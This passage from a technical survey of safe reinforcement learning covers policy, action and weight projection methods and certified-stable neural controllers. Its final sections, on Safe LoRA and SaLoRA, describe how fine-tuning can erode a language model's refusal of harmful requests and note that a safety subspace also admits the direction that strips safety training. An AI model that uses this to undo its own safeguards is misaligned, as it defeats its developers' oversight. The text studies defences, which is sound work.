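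FOCOPS and CUP did not repeat their earlier success. FOCOPS had a return of 5,296 and a cost of 26.7 on the humanoid, and a return of only 15.6 with a cost of 30.8 on the point robot. CUP had a return of 2,840 and a cost of 26.6 on the ant. On the point robot's button-pressing task, CUP had a return of 3.6 and a cost of 30.1, compared with 9.1 and 24.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. FOCOPS did have the best result on HalfCheetah, with a return of 2,871 and a cost of 20.3, ahead of CSPO's return of 2,008. *CAPSULE* (2026), which proposes another safe learning method, describes FOCOPS as comparatively simple but prone to instability.

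Both methods were also slow to correct violations. On the ant, FOCOPS took an average of 24 epochs to get back under the limit and CUP took 21, compared with 14 for PPO-Lagrangian and 5 for CSPO. Their shared rule for ν makes a lag likely, and their lower learning rate for ν, 0.01 compared with 0.035 for PPO-Lagrangian, may have made it worse. The humanoid was an exception. Both methods recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian there and had fewer violations.

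CSPO is a primal-dual method, but the part that distinguishes it comes from projection. When the policy is over its limit, CSPO adds the term

½α c(θ)² / ‖a‖²

to the Lagrangian loss, where α is between 0 and 1. At the current weights, a gradient step on this term alone points to the nearest point on the linearised boundary, and a step size of 1 covers a fraction α of the distance. With α = 0, CSPO becomes PPO-Lagrangian, so the difference between the two is a direct test of the added term. On the point robot's goal task it raised the return from 21.8 to 23.8 and cut the average recovery time from 7.1 epochs to 3.1. The designers of CSPO ran this comparison and chose α separately for walking and navigation, so the result deserves some of the same caution as the earlier papers.

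Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *CRAX* and had no new algorithm of their own to promote. Their benchmark has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and they trained each agent for 500 million time steps with ten seeds. They tested seven safe methods, including FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian but not CPO, PCPO or CUP. No method was best across the tasks. They found that confidence intervals narrow quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so the five seeds in the CSPO paper are a reasonable minimum.

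Other recent methods project gradients instead of policies. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) compares the direction that raises the reward with the one that lowers the cost. If the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, the algorithm removes the part of each that opposes the other and averages the results. For a reward direction of (1, 0) and a safety direction of (−1, 1), this leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), with an average of (0.25, 0.75). A small step in that direction improves both reward and safety, and the method needs only first derivatives.

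Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, weight the two remaining directions by the inverse of their lengths, so that neither dominates. They prove that with exact gradients and a small enough step, every update that resolves such a conflict raises the return and lowers a learned measure of long-term risk. In an emergency-braking test, their policy stayed safe from every state they evaluated and came within 1.05% of the optimum on average, while the constrained methods in the comparison either had larger gaps or broke the safety rule. The proof doesn't cover gradients estimated from rollouts, and policies can still be unsafe during training even if each update lowers the risk.

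## Projecting the action instead of the weights, 2018 to 2026

A robot can pass each action through a filter just before carrying it out, instead of searching for safe weights. The Lyapunov safety layer of Chow and colleagues is one such filter. Filtering takes little computation because an action has far fewer coordinates than a network has weights.

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues tested their filter on tasks with one to three action coordinates. Their policy network had two hidden layers of 100 units and about 11,000 weights. Projecting a three-coordinate action onto a half-space takes about 18 operations, while running the network to produce that action takes about 22,000.

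The filter has to run at every time step, though, rather than once per update. Over a batch of 50,000 steps it uses about 900,000 operations, compared with 66,000 to project 11,000 weights onto one half-space. It saves computation mostly by avoiding the Fisher matrix and the estimate of how the cost return changes with each weight. The set of safe actions is also usually much simpler than the set of safe weights.

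### The safety layer of 2018

Dalal and colleagues wanted to control physical systems such as data-centre cooling, where an operator can measure the quantity that matters but has no formula for how actions affect it. They call such a quantity a safety signal. If y(s) is its value in state s, they predict its value one step later as

y(s′) ≈ y(s) + z(s)ᵀu.

A small neural network outputs z(s), which lists how strongly each coordinate of the action u changes the signal. The prediction can depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is linear in the action. Keeping the signal at or below a limit k therefore restricts the action to a half-space, and the filter corrects a proposed action v with the usual formula:

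u = v − z · max(0, y + zᵀv − k) / ‖z‖².

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and a velocity of 1 would move the ball by 0.1 before the next decision, so z = 0.1. If the policy outputs a velocity of 2, the predicted position is 1.05, which is 0.15 too far. The correction is 0.1 × 0.15/0.01 = 1.5, so the ball moves at 0.5 and stops at the limit.

With several signals, the layer computes a separate correction for each signal and applies only the correction with the largest multiplier. This gives the nearest safe action if at most one constraint is active, but it can fail in a corner, where constraints meet. For example, if both coordinates of the action must be at most zero and the policy proposes (1, 2), the layer corrects only the second coordinate and outputs (1, 0), which still violates the first constraint. Dalal and colleagues argue that a moving object usually has only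 one nearest obstacle, and they saw no problems near corners in their tests.

The prediction model was trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, minimising the squared prediction error. One hidden layer of 10 units was enough. Repeating one random action throughout each episode helped the model predict the signal more accurately, but the filter then protected the agent less well, so the variety of the data mattered more than prediction accuracy.

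The filter looks only one step ahead, so it works when one action, or a few, can prevent a violation. A spaceship controlled by its thrusters can't stop at once, so Dalal and colleagues set its limit 0.05 short of each wall in a corridor of width 1.

They trained DDPG with the filter on two ball tasks and two spaceship tasks, with ten random seeds each, and ran an evaluation episode after every training episode. No evaluation episode with the filter ended in a violation. DDPG alone violated the constraints repeatedly, and so did DDPG with a penalty for approaching the walls, at all six penalty distances they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the version with the filter learned to reach the target. A crash ended the episode, so the other agents seldom got far enough to earn a reward.

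These counts start after the random episodes used to fit the model, some of which could end in violations. For real equipment, Dalal and colleagues suggest setting a cautious limit during that stage and having a conservative backup controller take over when the system reaches it. No theorem covers errors in the learned model, so the zero violations are evidence only about four simple simulations.

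### Layers that can be trained with the network

As with the Lyapunov safety layer, an algorithm can train the network through this correction, but this becomes harder with several constraints. According to Dalal and colleagues, the 2017 method OptLayer ran an iterative quadratic program solver every time the network produced an action, and its designers wrote the constraints for their robot arm by hand.

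Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, replaced the solver with a formula for constraints of the form

l(s) ≤ A(s)u ≤ k(s),

where each row of the matrix A(s) defines one linear function of the action, with a lower and an upper limit. Their layer outputs

u = v + A⁺[max(0, l − Av) − max(0, Av − k)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

This moves each violated quantity exactly to its limit and leaves the others unchanged. It requires that some action satisfies all the constraints and that no row of A is a linear combination of the others. A can therefore have no more rows than the action has coordinates. If each obstacle needed its own row, a vehicle with two controls couldn't use the formula to avoid three obstacles at once.

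The layer's output is usually not the nearest safe action. For example, if the constraints are x + y ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2 and the proposed action is (3, 1), the second constraint already holds, so the layer keeps y at 1 and reduces x until the sum is 2. This gives (1, 1), but the nearest safe action is (2, 0). Min and Azizan prove that if the network alone can approximate every continuous function, then with the layer it can approximate every continuous function that satisfies the constraints.

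They also describe a version for any convex set of actions, which returns to exact projection and needs a solver. Among the earlier layers they review, DC3 corrects the output with a series of gradient steps, and RAYEN starts from a known point inside the safe set and moves from there. The table compares the information these layers require.

| Layer | Required knowledge | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
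| Dalal and colleagues | A measured signal, its limit and logged transitions | None if the model is wrong or two constraints are active |
| OptLayer | Constraints written by hand | Safe, up to the solver's accuracy |
| DC3 | Formulas for the constraint functions | Safe only in the limit of many steps, for linear constraints |
| RAYEN | One convex set that is the same in every state | Always safe |
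| HardNet, formula | A, l and k in every state | Always safe |
| HardNet, solver | A convex set in every state | Safe, up to the solver's accuracy |

"Safe" here means that the action satisfies the constraints given to the layer, so whether the robot avoids an accident depends on where those constraints came from. Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles, using a control barrier function B for each. B(s) is at least zero when the state s is inside a safe region, and the constraint dB/dt ≥ −αB limits how fast B can shrink as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. If the vehicle's motion depends linearly on its controls, this constraint is a linear inequality in the action, but writing that inequality requires a known model of the vehicle.

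HardNet had no violations and an average cost of 519, where lower is better. A filter around a hand-designed controller was also safe but had a cost of 948, because it could only stay close to a controller that ignored the obstacles. An unconstrained network reached 422 by violating the constraints heavily, and DC3 reached 480 with smaller violations. HardNet took 2.7 ms on the test set, compared with 579 ms for the filter that solved a quadratic program at each step. Training it took 370 minutes, compared with 256 for the unconstrained network.

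### Corrections to the learning algorithm

A filter that protects the robot can still distort training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) showed how this happens in Q-learning, which estimates the return Q(s, u) from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Projecting that action onto the safe set generally does not give the best safe action.

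Suppose Q = −(x − 3)² − 4(y − 1)² in some state, and an action is safe when x + y ≤ 2. The best action overall is (3, 1), and its projection onto the safe set is (2, 0), where Q is −5. The action (1.4, 0.6) is also safe and has a higher Q of −3.2. Projection treats the two coordinates equally, although moving y away from its best value lowers Q four times as much as moving x by the same distance.

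A second problem is that the robot never carries out unsafe actions, so it has no data on them, and its estimate of Q may peak anywhere outside the safe set. Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest Q within the safe set, and applying the same restriction when computing training targets. This solves both problems, but it can be harder than projection because a neural network's estimate of Q may have many peaks.

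Policy gradient methods can keep the projection if they account for it in the gradient. A deterministic policy outputs a single action v. A small change dv in this proposed action changes the executed action by M dv, where M is a matrix that removes any movement across the active boundary. For flat boundaries, M is the matrix P from Rosen's method, applied to the action instead of the weights. For curved boundaries, M also contains a term for the curvature. In an example with a flat boundary, the policy proposes (3, 1), the robot executes (2, 0), and the return rises fastest in the direction (3, 1). The corrected direction is then (1, −1). An algorithm that leaves M out generally gets a biased gradient.

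A stochastic policy draws v at random, and its gradient depends on how the probability of each action changes with the weights. Projection sends many samples to the same boundary point, so the executed actions have no ordinary probability density there. Gros and colleagues prove that the algorithm can use the log-probability of the original sample v with the advantage of the executed action u. Suppose v is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the upper limit is 1. Samples of 1.5 and 3 both become 1. The algorithm should use the slopes of the original samples' log-probabilities with respect to the mean, which are −0.5 and 1. Evaluating the same formula at the executed action would give −1 for both.

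### When many proposals lead to one action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses action aliasing, in which projection maps different unsafe actions to the same safe one. With the constraint x + y ≤ 2, the proposed actions (2.5, 0.5), (3, 1) and (4, 2) all become (2, 0) and earn the same return. The agent therefore can't learn which of them is closest to being safe, and the policy can get stuck even when the gradient is correct.

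The effect depends on where the filter is placed. If it is part of the environment, the learning algorithm treats the filter's effect as part of the environment's response to an action. If it is part of the policy, the algorithm differentiates through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases. Every update is also the same if the policy is stochastic and the critic evaluates only states, as in the algorithm A2C.

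The two arrangements differ for deterministic policies whose critic evaluates actions. Suppose the best action is (0.5, 0.5), inside the safe set, and the return falls with the squared distance from it. The policy proposes (3, 1) and the robot executes (2, 0). With the filter inside the policy, the gradient moves the proposal along the boundary until it reaches (2, 2) and the robot executes (1, 1). The return now rises fastest in the direction (−1, −1), into the safe set, but M removes that direction and learning stops. M has lost rank, so some changes in the proposal have no effect on the executed action. If the action has only one coordinate, the gradient is zero whenever the filter intervenes.

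With the filter in the environment, an exact critic would give (2, 2) and (1, 1) the same value, so there would be no slope between them either. A trained critic is approximate, and its errors can create a slope that moves the policy back towards the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the filter is inside the policy.

There are three main remedies, all based on the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, multiplied by a weight w:

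- **Reward penalty.** With the filter in the environment, the algorithm subtracts this amount from the reward.
- **Distance loss.** With the filter inside the policy, the algorithm adds it to the policy's training loss. The pull fades as the proposal approaches the boundary, so the policy tends to stop there.
- **Penalty critic.** Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict the total future penalty from each proposed action. This accounts for later interventions as well as the current one, and in their illustration it brings the policy into the interior of the safe set.

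They tested these on a pendulum, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and seeker, a navigation task with three obstacles. Each result covers seven training runs. The table shows average returns for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy, using the best of four values of w for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Filter and remedy | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
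| In the environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 |
| In the environment, reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 |
| In the policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 |
| In the policy, distance loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 |
| In the policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter inside the policy performed much worse on the two harder tasks, where several runs failed to converge. The remedies largely removed this disadvantage. The penalty critic did better on the two balancing tasks, where the best action is often well inside the safe set, and the distance loss did better in seeker, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. Because w was chosen by the reported returns, the comparison somewhat favours the remedies. A bad choice of w can sharply reduce returns, as when the reward penalty with w = 2 lowered the pendulum return to −45.5.

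The A2C results confirmed that the two unmodified arrangements are equivalent, as both averaged a return of −177 on the pendulum. The reward penalty raised this to −24.6 at best and the distance loss to −7.1. In seeker, however, every remedy made A2C slightly worse. Differentiating through the filter also multiplied the computation by 2 to 10. For a deterministic policy, a filter in the environment is therefore a sensible first choice, and moving it into the policy makes sense only if the extra return justifies the extra computation.

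### Safe action sets from a simulated recovery

All these filters need a set of safe actions that takes the future into account. Computing every state from which a robot can stay safe is impractical when there are many state variables. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) introduces PS2-RL, a method that avoids this computation.

They start with a small base set of states around an equilibrium, such as hovering, where a simple linear controller provably keeps the robot safe. A separate backup policy is meant to return the robot to this set. A state counts as recoverable if a simulation of the backup policy stays safe and ends in the base set within a fixed time. At each step, the filter simulates this recovery and computes how the current action would change the safety margin at each point along it. This gives linear inequalities in the action, and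 the filter projects the action onto the set they define. The backup policy's action always satisfies them, so the set is never empty.

Training has two phases. Phase I trains the backup policy by reinforcement learning, with a value of βᴺ (β < 1) for reaching the base set safely in N steps and zero for failing. Phase II trains the task policy with the projection layer in place. Nobody has to verify the backup network, because the simulation shows when it would fail from a state, and that state then doesn't count as recoverable. A poor backup policy therefore makes the robot more cautious without making it less safe.

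The proof assumes that the robot starts in a recoverable state, that the model is exact and has no random disturbances, and that the filter runs often enough. The implementation checks the recovery at a finite number of points.

In the main test, a simulated quadrotor with 10 state variables and 4 controls had to follow a vertical loop that reached 3.5 metres, under a ceiling of 3 metres. Over 10,000 episodes from ten training runs, PS2-RL never broke the ceiling limit, and its typical position error was 0.59 metres. With a hand-designed backup policy instead of the learned one, it was also always safe, but the error rose to 1.34 metres. Model predictive shielding, which switches to a recovery controller when the task policy's action would be unsafe, was safe with an error of 1.99 metres. CPO was safe in 70% of episodes, with an error of 10.62 metres. The learned backup policy gave the task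 policy more room to manoeuvre because it could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one.

The projection had 4 variables and 110 inequalities: 101 for points along the recovery, one for the base set and eight for the limits on the controls. A decision took 0.62 ms on a data-centre graphics processor. Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities to 312, the decision time to 0.82 ms and Phase II training from 12.75 to 14.38 hours, and the robot was still always safe. These results are strong evidence that exact action projection can be fast enough for a robot of this size. They don't show how the method handles model errors, because the tests were simulations, and Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and real hardware to future work.

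### A learned substitute for projection

PS2-RL and the solver version of HardNet need a convex set of actions. For non-convex sets, *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (Chzhen and Donti, 2026) trains an autoencoder to approximate the projection. The encoder turns a point into a code, and the decoder turns the code back into a point. The method, FAB, encodes the proposed action, moves the code to the nearest point in a ball if it lies outside, and decodes the result. Projection onto a ball only requires shortening a vector, so the whole correction is a single pass through two small networks.

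The method works only if codes inside the ball decode to safe actions. The autoencoder first learns to reproduce examples of safe actions. Training then adds a discriminator, a third network that learns to classify actions as safe or unsafe. Further loss terms place safe actions inside the ball and unsafe ones outside, and train the decoder to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as safe and that cover the safe set evenly. The designer needs labelled examples of safe and unsafe actions, but no formula for the boundary of the safe set.

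On optimisation problems with 2 to 10 variables and non-convex constraints, FAB produced feasible points close to 100% of the time in a fraction of a millisecond. Chzhen and Donti also report that FAB produced safer actions than PPO, TRPO and their constrained variants in reinforcement learning tasks.

FAB does not guarantee that an action is safe. At 20 decisions per second, even a success rate of 99.9% would mean an unsafe action every 50 seconds on average. Unlike a projection, FAB can also alter an action that is already safe, and may even make it unsafe, because its autoencoder doesn't reproduce its inputs perfectly. If the safe set has two separate pieces, the decoder can't cover both without also producing unsafe points, because a continuous function maps a ball to a connected set. Chzhen and Donti recommend FAB for systems where speed matters more than strict safety. That excludes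 many robots, and for convex sets PS2-RL is fast enough that there is little reason to accept the risk.

### Removing the filter

Cao and colleagues object that action projection doesn't certify the weights, and PS2-RL illustrates this. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained quadrotor policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%. The task rewarded following a loop that went through the ceiling, and training with the filter in place didn't require the network to learn to avoid the ceiling.

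The deployed policy includes the filter, just as it includes the network's last layer. The safety guarantee covers the network and filter together, and it holds for any weights, even before training. Yun and colleagues also trained a network without the filter and added the filter afterwards. The robot was always safe, but its tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than when the network had trained with the filter.

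This reply is sound as long as the filter keeps running, which requires an accurate model, reliable measurements of the robot's state and enough computing power at every time step. Anyone who copies the network to another machine has to copy the filter too, and check that its model still applies. With safe weights, the robot could run without a filter, although someone would still need a model or tests to establish that the weights were safe. Penalising interventions can make a network less dependent on its filter, but in the quadrotor tests of Markgraf and colleagues, the strongest reward penalty only reduced the average number of interventions from 194 to 46.

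## Weight sets simple enough to project onto, 2021 to 2026

A policy with safe weights needs no filter, but a neural network's full set of safe weights is too complicated to project onto. Some researchers project onto a simpler set instead. They use the weights covered by a stability proof for small neural controllers, and a linear subspace of weight changes that they associate with safe behaviour for large language models.

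### Stability as a condition on the weights

A controller is stable if it brings the system back to a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright. To prove stability, engineers look for a Lyapunov function that shrinks at every time step. They usually choose ζᵀPζ, where ζ combines the system's state with the controller's memory, and P is a matrix they have to find.

The network's activation functions complicate the proof because they are nonlinear, but they have simple bounds. For example, tanh(z) lies between 0 and z, so a proof that works for every function within those bounds also works for tanh. The proof then reduces to showing that a symmetric matrix built from P, the weights and a model of the system has no negative eigenvalues.

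If every entry of such a matrix is linear in the unknowns, the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Its solutions form a convex set, because averaging two matrices with no negative eigenvalues gives another matrix with none. Finding the nearest solution is a semidefinite program, the type of problem that Bou Ammar and colleagues solved in their lifelong learner. In the stability condition, the weights are multiplied by P and by each other, so the entries are not linear, but a change of variables can make them linear.

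Suppose a controller with two weights, β and v, moves a system from position x to β·tanh(vx). Since tanh(z) is never larger in size than z, the distance from zero can't grow if |βv| ≤ 1. As with the earlier policy u = θ₂θ₁s, these weights form a non-convex set: the midpoint of the safe pairs (0.1, 4) and (4, 0.1) is unsafe. Now replace v with two new variables, a positive number Λ and v̂ = Λv, and require

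β² ≤ Λ and v̂² ≤ Λ.

Both inequalities describe convex sets. The first, for example, holds exactly when the matrix with rows (Λ, β) and (β, 1) has no negative eigenvalues. The two inequalities together imply β²v² = β²v̂²/Λ² ≤ 1, and for every pair with |βv| ≤ 1, some Λ satisfies both. With Λ = 0.04 for the first pair and 25 for the second, the midpoint in the new variables has β = 2.05, v̂ = 1.33 and Λ = 12.52. This gives v ≈ 0.106 and βv ≈ 0.22, so the midpoint is safe.

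### Projection by semidefinite programming

*Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) trains recurrent networks, which keep a memory of past measurements. The method requires a linear model of the system and bounds on whatever the model leaves out. It alternates between a policy gradient step that ignores stability and a semidefinite program that projects the weights back onto a set certified to keep the system stable.

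Their stability matrix contains both P and its inverse. To make the condition linear, they replace P with a tangent approximation. For a single number q, this means replacing 1/q with 2p − p²q, where p is the current value of 1/q. The tangent never lies above the curve, so the linear condition is stricter than the original, and any weights that meet it are stable. The algorithm recomputes the tangent after each projection. The weights it has just found always satisfy the updated condition, so the next projection always has a solution.

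The first projection needs a starting value of P, which Gu and colleagues calculate with a standard method for designing linear controllers. The network can start out unstable, but its first rollouts then have no stability guarantee. The program also penalises changes to P, so its solution is not always the nearest certified set of weights.

The tests covered six simulated systems. Two versions of a pendulum had two state variables each. A pole on a cart, a two-link pendulum and a car steering in its lane had four each, and a power grid with ten generators had 20. Each network had 16 memory variables and 16 activation units, or 20 of each for the grid, which implies about 830 to 2,100 weights per network.

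Gu and colleagues report that trajectories converged on every task when they used projection. The same policy gradient method without projection left some trajectories diverging on every task except steering, where the car is stable even without control. On the cart, the car and the grid, the projected method reached its best performance after a single step. This suggests that much of its performance came from the system's equations of motion, which the projection uses and plain policy gradient doesn't. Each result covers only three random seeds.

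*Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) replaced the tangent approximation with a full change of variables, like the one in the two-weight example. For linear systems, the resulting LMI is equivalent to the original stability condition. On a nonlinear pendulum, the new controller with four activation units slightly outperformed one of the earlier type with eight.

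They also tested the method with a learned model, training a small network to predict the pendulum's motion and guaranteeing stability only for that network. The resulting controller brought the true simulated pendulum upright from all 49 starting points they tried. The learned model's mean squared error was only around 10⁻⁷, so the test doesn't show how much model error the method tolerates.

A change of variables also changes the distance that the projection minimises, so the nearest point in the new variables may be far away in the original weights. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, therefore project twice. They first find a suitable P and Λ in the new variables, then hold these fixed and project the original weights. In the two-weight example, fixing Λ restricts the weights to the box |β| ≤ √Λ and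 |v| ≤ 1/√Λ. If training proposes (1.5, 0.9), projecting onto the box for Λ = 1 moves it to (1, 0.9), while projecting onto the box for Λ = 2 moves it to (1.41, 0.71), less than half as far. Projecting twice gave less variation between runs and fewer sudden drops in reward than training directly in the new variables.

The method can also limit how strongly the system amplifies disturbances. In one test, the reward for controlling a pendulum penalised only the torque. Unconstrained networks learned to apply no torque, which does not keep the pendulum upright. The projected network kept it stable and incurred a tenth of the penalty of a linear controller with the same guarantee.

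### How solving time grows

The number of variables in these semidefinite programs grows with the square of the number of activation units. Solving time usually grows with the cube of the number of variables, according to Gu and colleagues, and therefore with the sixth power of the number of units. Junnarkar and colleagues (2024) also report sixth-power growth, with the number of operations proportional to (n + m)⁶ for n state variables and m activation units.

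Doubling both the number of state variables and the number of units multiplies the computation by 64. For a system with two state variables, going from 16 units to the 96 in CPO's networks multiplies the computation by about 26,000, so a projection that took one second would take about seven hours. Gu and colleagues completed each experiment in tens of minutes on a 36-core machine, but only because their networks were small.

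One remedy is to project less often, which Junnarkar and colleagues tried on the pendulum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cost was 0.02 when they projected at every update, 0.05 at every fifth and 0.23 at every twentieth. Their standard settings gave costs from 0.02 to 0.05 in different parts of the test, so only the increase to 0.23 is clear. Projecting less often also leaves the networks between projections without a guarantee.

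Larger networks did worse because training became unstable. The cost was 0.00 with 8 units, 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32. For this method, training problems could limit network size before solving time does.

Junnarkar and colleagues also tried replacing the semidefinite programs with a penalty that applies when the stability matrix has an eigenvalue of the wrong sign. This version performed about as well as projection on the pendulum, but its results were inconsistent across examples and depended on the size of the penalty. It also provides no guarantees during training, although one can check the final weights.

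Splitting the projection into easier ones can make it faster to solve. *LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) does this for the outputs of a network that designs controllers or stability certificates for a family of systems. Its layer repeatedly combines two projections. One makes the matrix consistent with the design variables, which requires only linear algebra. The other sets negative eigenvalues to zero. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1. Setting the −1 to zero gives the nearest matrix with no negative eigenvalues, in which every entry is 1.5. The process converges to a point that satisfies the LMI, but stopping early can leave a small violation. The same method could speed up each projection of a policy's weights, but the number of variables would still grow with the square of the number of units.

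### Parameters that are always stable

Some sets can be parameterized so that projection is unnecessary. The system x(k+1) = a·x(k) is stable when a lies between −1 and 1. If an algorithm sets a = tanh(w) and trains w, every value of w gives a stable system, so ordinary gradient steps cannot leave the safe set.

*Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) extended this idea to neural controllers. It builds on the Youla parameterisation, a 1970s technique that describes all stabilising controllers of a linear system in terms of one known controller. The engineer provides that base controller and an observer, a model that predicts the next measurement. A neural network receives the prediction error and adds a correction to the base controller's action.

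If the model is linear and exact, the network's corrections don't affect the prediction errors, because the observer receives the robot's action as an input and includes its effect in the prediction. The network therefore can't create an unstable feedback loop, and the whole system is stable as long as the network itself is stable. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) is stable for every setting of its trainable parameters.

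Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, worked out which controllers this method covers. They require a strict form of stability, in which any two trajectories with the same inputs converge wherever they start. The method covers every controller that meets this requirement for linear systems, and for nonlinear systems whose full state the controller can measure. For nonlinear systems with hidden state variables and unknown disturbances, they can guarantee only a weaker form of stability.

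They tested the method on a linear system whose best controller lies very close to the unstable region. Across ten seeds, their networks converged smoothly to near-optimal cost. Similar networks that received the raw measurements instead of the prediction errors never came close to the optimum. Some of these appeared stable over the 100-second training runs but became unstable in longer ones.

When the model is inexact, the network's corrections do affect the prediction errors, so the method must also limit how strongly the network responds. Barbara and colleagues did this for a cart balancing a pole whose mass could be between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. Their policies remained stable in runs much longer than the training runs, whereas a standard recurrent network could become unstable, for instance when the pole was light.

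This approach avoids semidefinite programs during training, but it needs a base controller and an observer. Running a large REN can also be slow because each output requires solving an equation. The projection method in Junnarkar and colleagues' 2024 paper needs no stabilising base controller.

### Safe controllers without a certificate, and stable ones that are unsafe

A stability certificate is sufficient but not necessary for stability, so projection can rule out good controllers. For example, if a system moves from x to 1.2x + u at each step, the policy u = −tanh(x) returns it to zero from any starting point within about 5 of zero. The certificate excludes this policy because the bounds it uses for tanh also include the zero function, which would apply no control and let x grow by 20% per step.

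No controller limited to actions between −1 and 1 can stabilise this system from every starting point, because x keeps growing once it exceeds 5. Requiring a certificate for all starting points therefore excludes every controller that respects the limit. Narrower bounds that hold over only part of the range can help. Gu and colleagues used such bounds for the nonlinear pendulum. Their bounds are valid for angles up to 1.4 radians, so the proof covers only trajectories that stay within that range.

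The certified set can also contain unsafe controllers, because a stable system may hit an obstacle on its way to the target. Gu and colleagues guarantee that after k steps, the state's distance from the target is at most √κ·ρᵏ times its starting value, where κ is the condition number of P and ρ is the chosen rate of decay. If ρ = 0.98, as in most of their tests, and κ = 100, the bound allows the distance to grow tenfold at first and takes 114 steps to fall back to the starting distance. Keeping the system away from obstacles would require a separate constraint.

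### Projecting changes to a language model

Solving semidefinite programs is infeasible for language models with billions of weights, but projecting onto a linear subspace is easy. The usual application is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when the new data contains nothing harmful.

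Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large model. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a change ΔW = BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and B has 8 columns, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

*Safe LoRA* (2024) projects these changes after training. For each layer, it computes

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned,

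where the aligned model has had safety training and the unaligned one has not. By default these are the chat model and the base model that many developers publish together, so the user doesn't have to train either. The method then projects ΔW onto the directions in V. If the original and projected changes are similar enough, it keeps the original. Otherwise it uses the projection.

For example, suppose V contains only the direction (1, 0), and the threshold for cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) is 0.85. A change of (3, 1) projects to (3, 0), with a similarity of 0.95, so the method leaves it unchanged. A change of (1, 3) projects to (1, 0), with a similarity of 0.32, so the method replaces it with (1, 0).

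In a real model, the columns of V may span the whole space, in which case an exact projection would change nothing. Safe LoRA's practical version instead multiplies ΔW by VVᵀ/‖V‖, which emphasises the directions in which V is largest. This isn't strictly a projection, because applying it twice gives a different result from applying it once. The method needs no rollouts or constraint gradient.

SaLoRA acts during training instead. It adds a fixed matrix to each adapted layer to keep the trainable changes from disturbing the model's responses to harmful prompts. The matrix is computed in advance from the model's internal features on such prompts.

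The table shows the percentage of harmful responses from four models in the SaLoRA paper's tests, which used requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts. Each model has two results after fine-tuning.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0 | 23.7 and 31.7 | 15.7 and 14.5 |
| Second | 0.0 | 15.7 and 13.8 | 10.1 and 9.4 |
| Third | 1.4 | 11.7 and 8.7 | 8.5 and 6.7 |
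| Fourth | 47.8 | 82.5 and 71.7 | 63.0 and 66.7 |

Safe LoRA reversed between 21% and 56% of the increase caused by fine-tuning. *SaLoRA* reports that its method kept the rate close to the original, which is a much better result but comes from the method's own designers.

### What a safety subspace admits

The subspace depends on the two reference models. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), which compares its own method with Safe LoRA, found that Mistral-7B-Instruct worked poorly as the aligned model and used Zephyr-7B instead. *SafeMERGE* (2025) found that the standard instruction-tuned Qwen-2 was not a sufficient reference either. Cao and colleagues note that their method needs no aligned reference model.

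Even with good reference models, a linear subspace that contains a change also contains its opposite. The change V turns the unaligned model into the aligned one, and −V removes the safety training again. An exact projection therefore leaves −V untouched, just as it does V. The practical formula doesn't separate them either, since reversing the sign of ΔW only reverses the sign of the result.

*Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) treats a large distance between a change and its projection as a sign of lost alignment. Yet with an exact projection, that distance would be zero for −V, the change that undoes alignment completely. The subspace contains the directions in which safety training changed the weights, and changes along them can be safe or unsafe. Safe LoRA may reduce harmful responses partly because it removes some of the fine-tuning. Comparing it with removing an equal amount of the fine-tuning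 in random directions would test this.

The subspace can also exclude harmless changes that a new task requires, because the projection removes every change in a direction that safety training never used.

### Projecting reinforcement learning gradients

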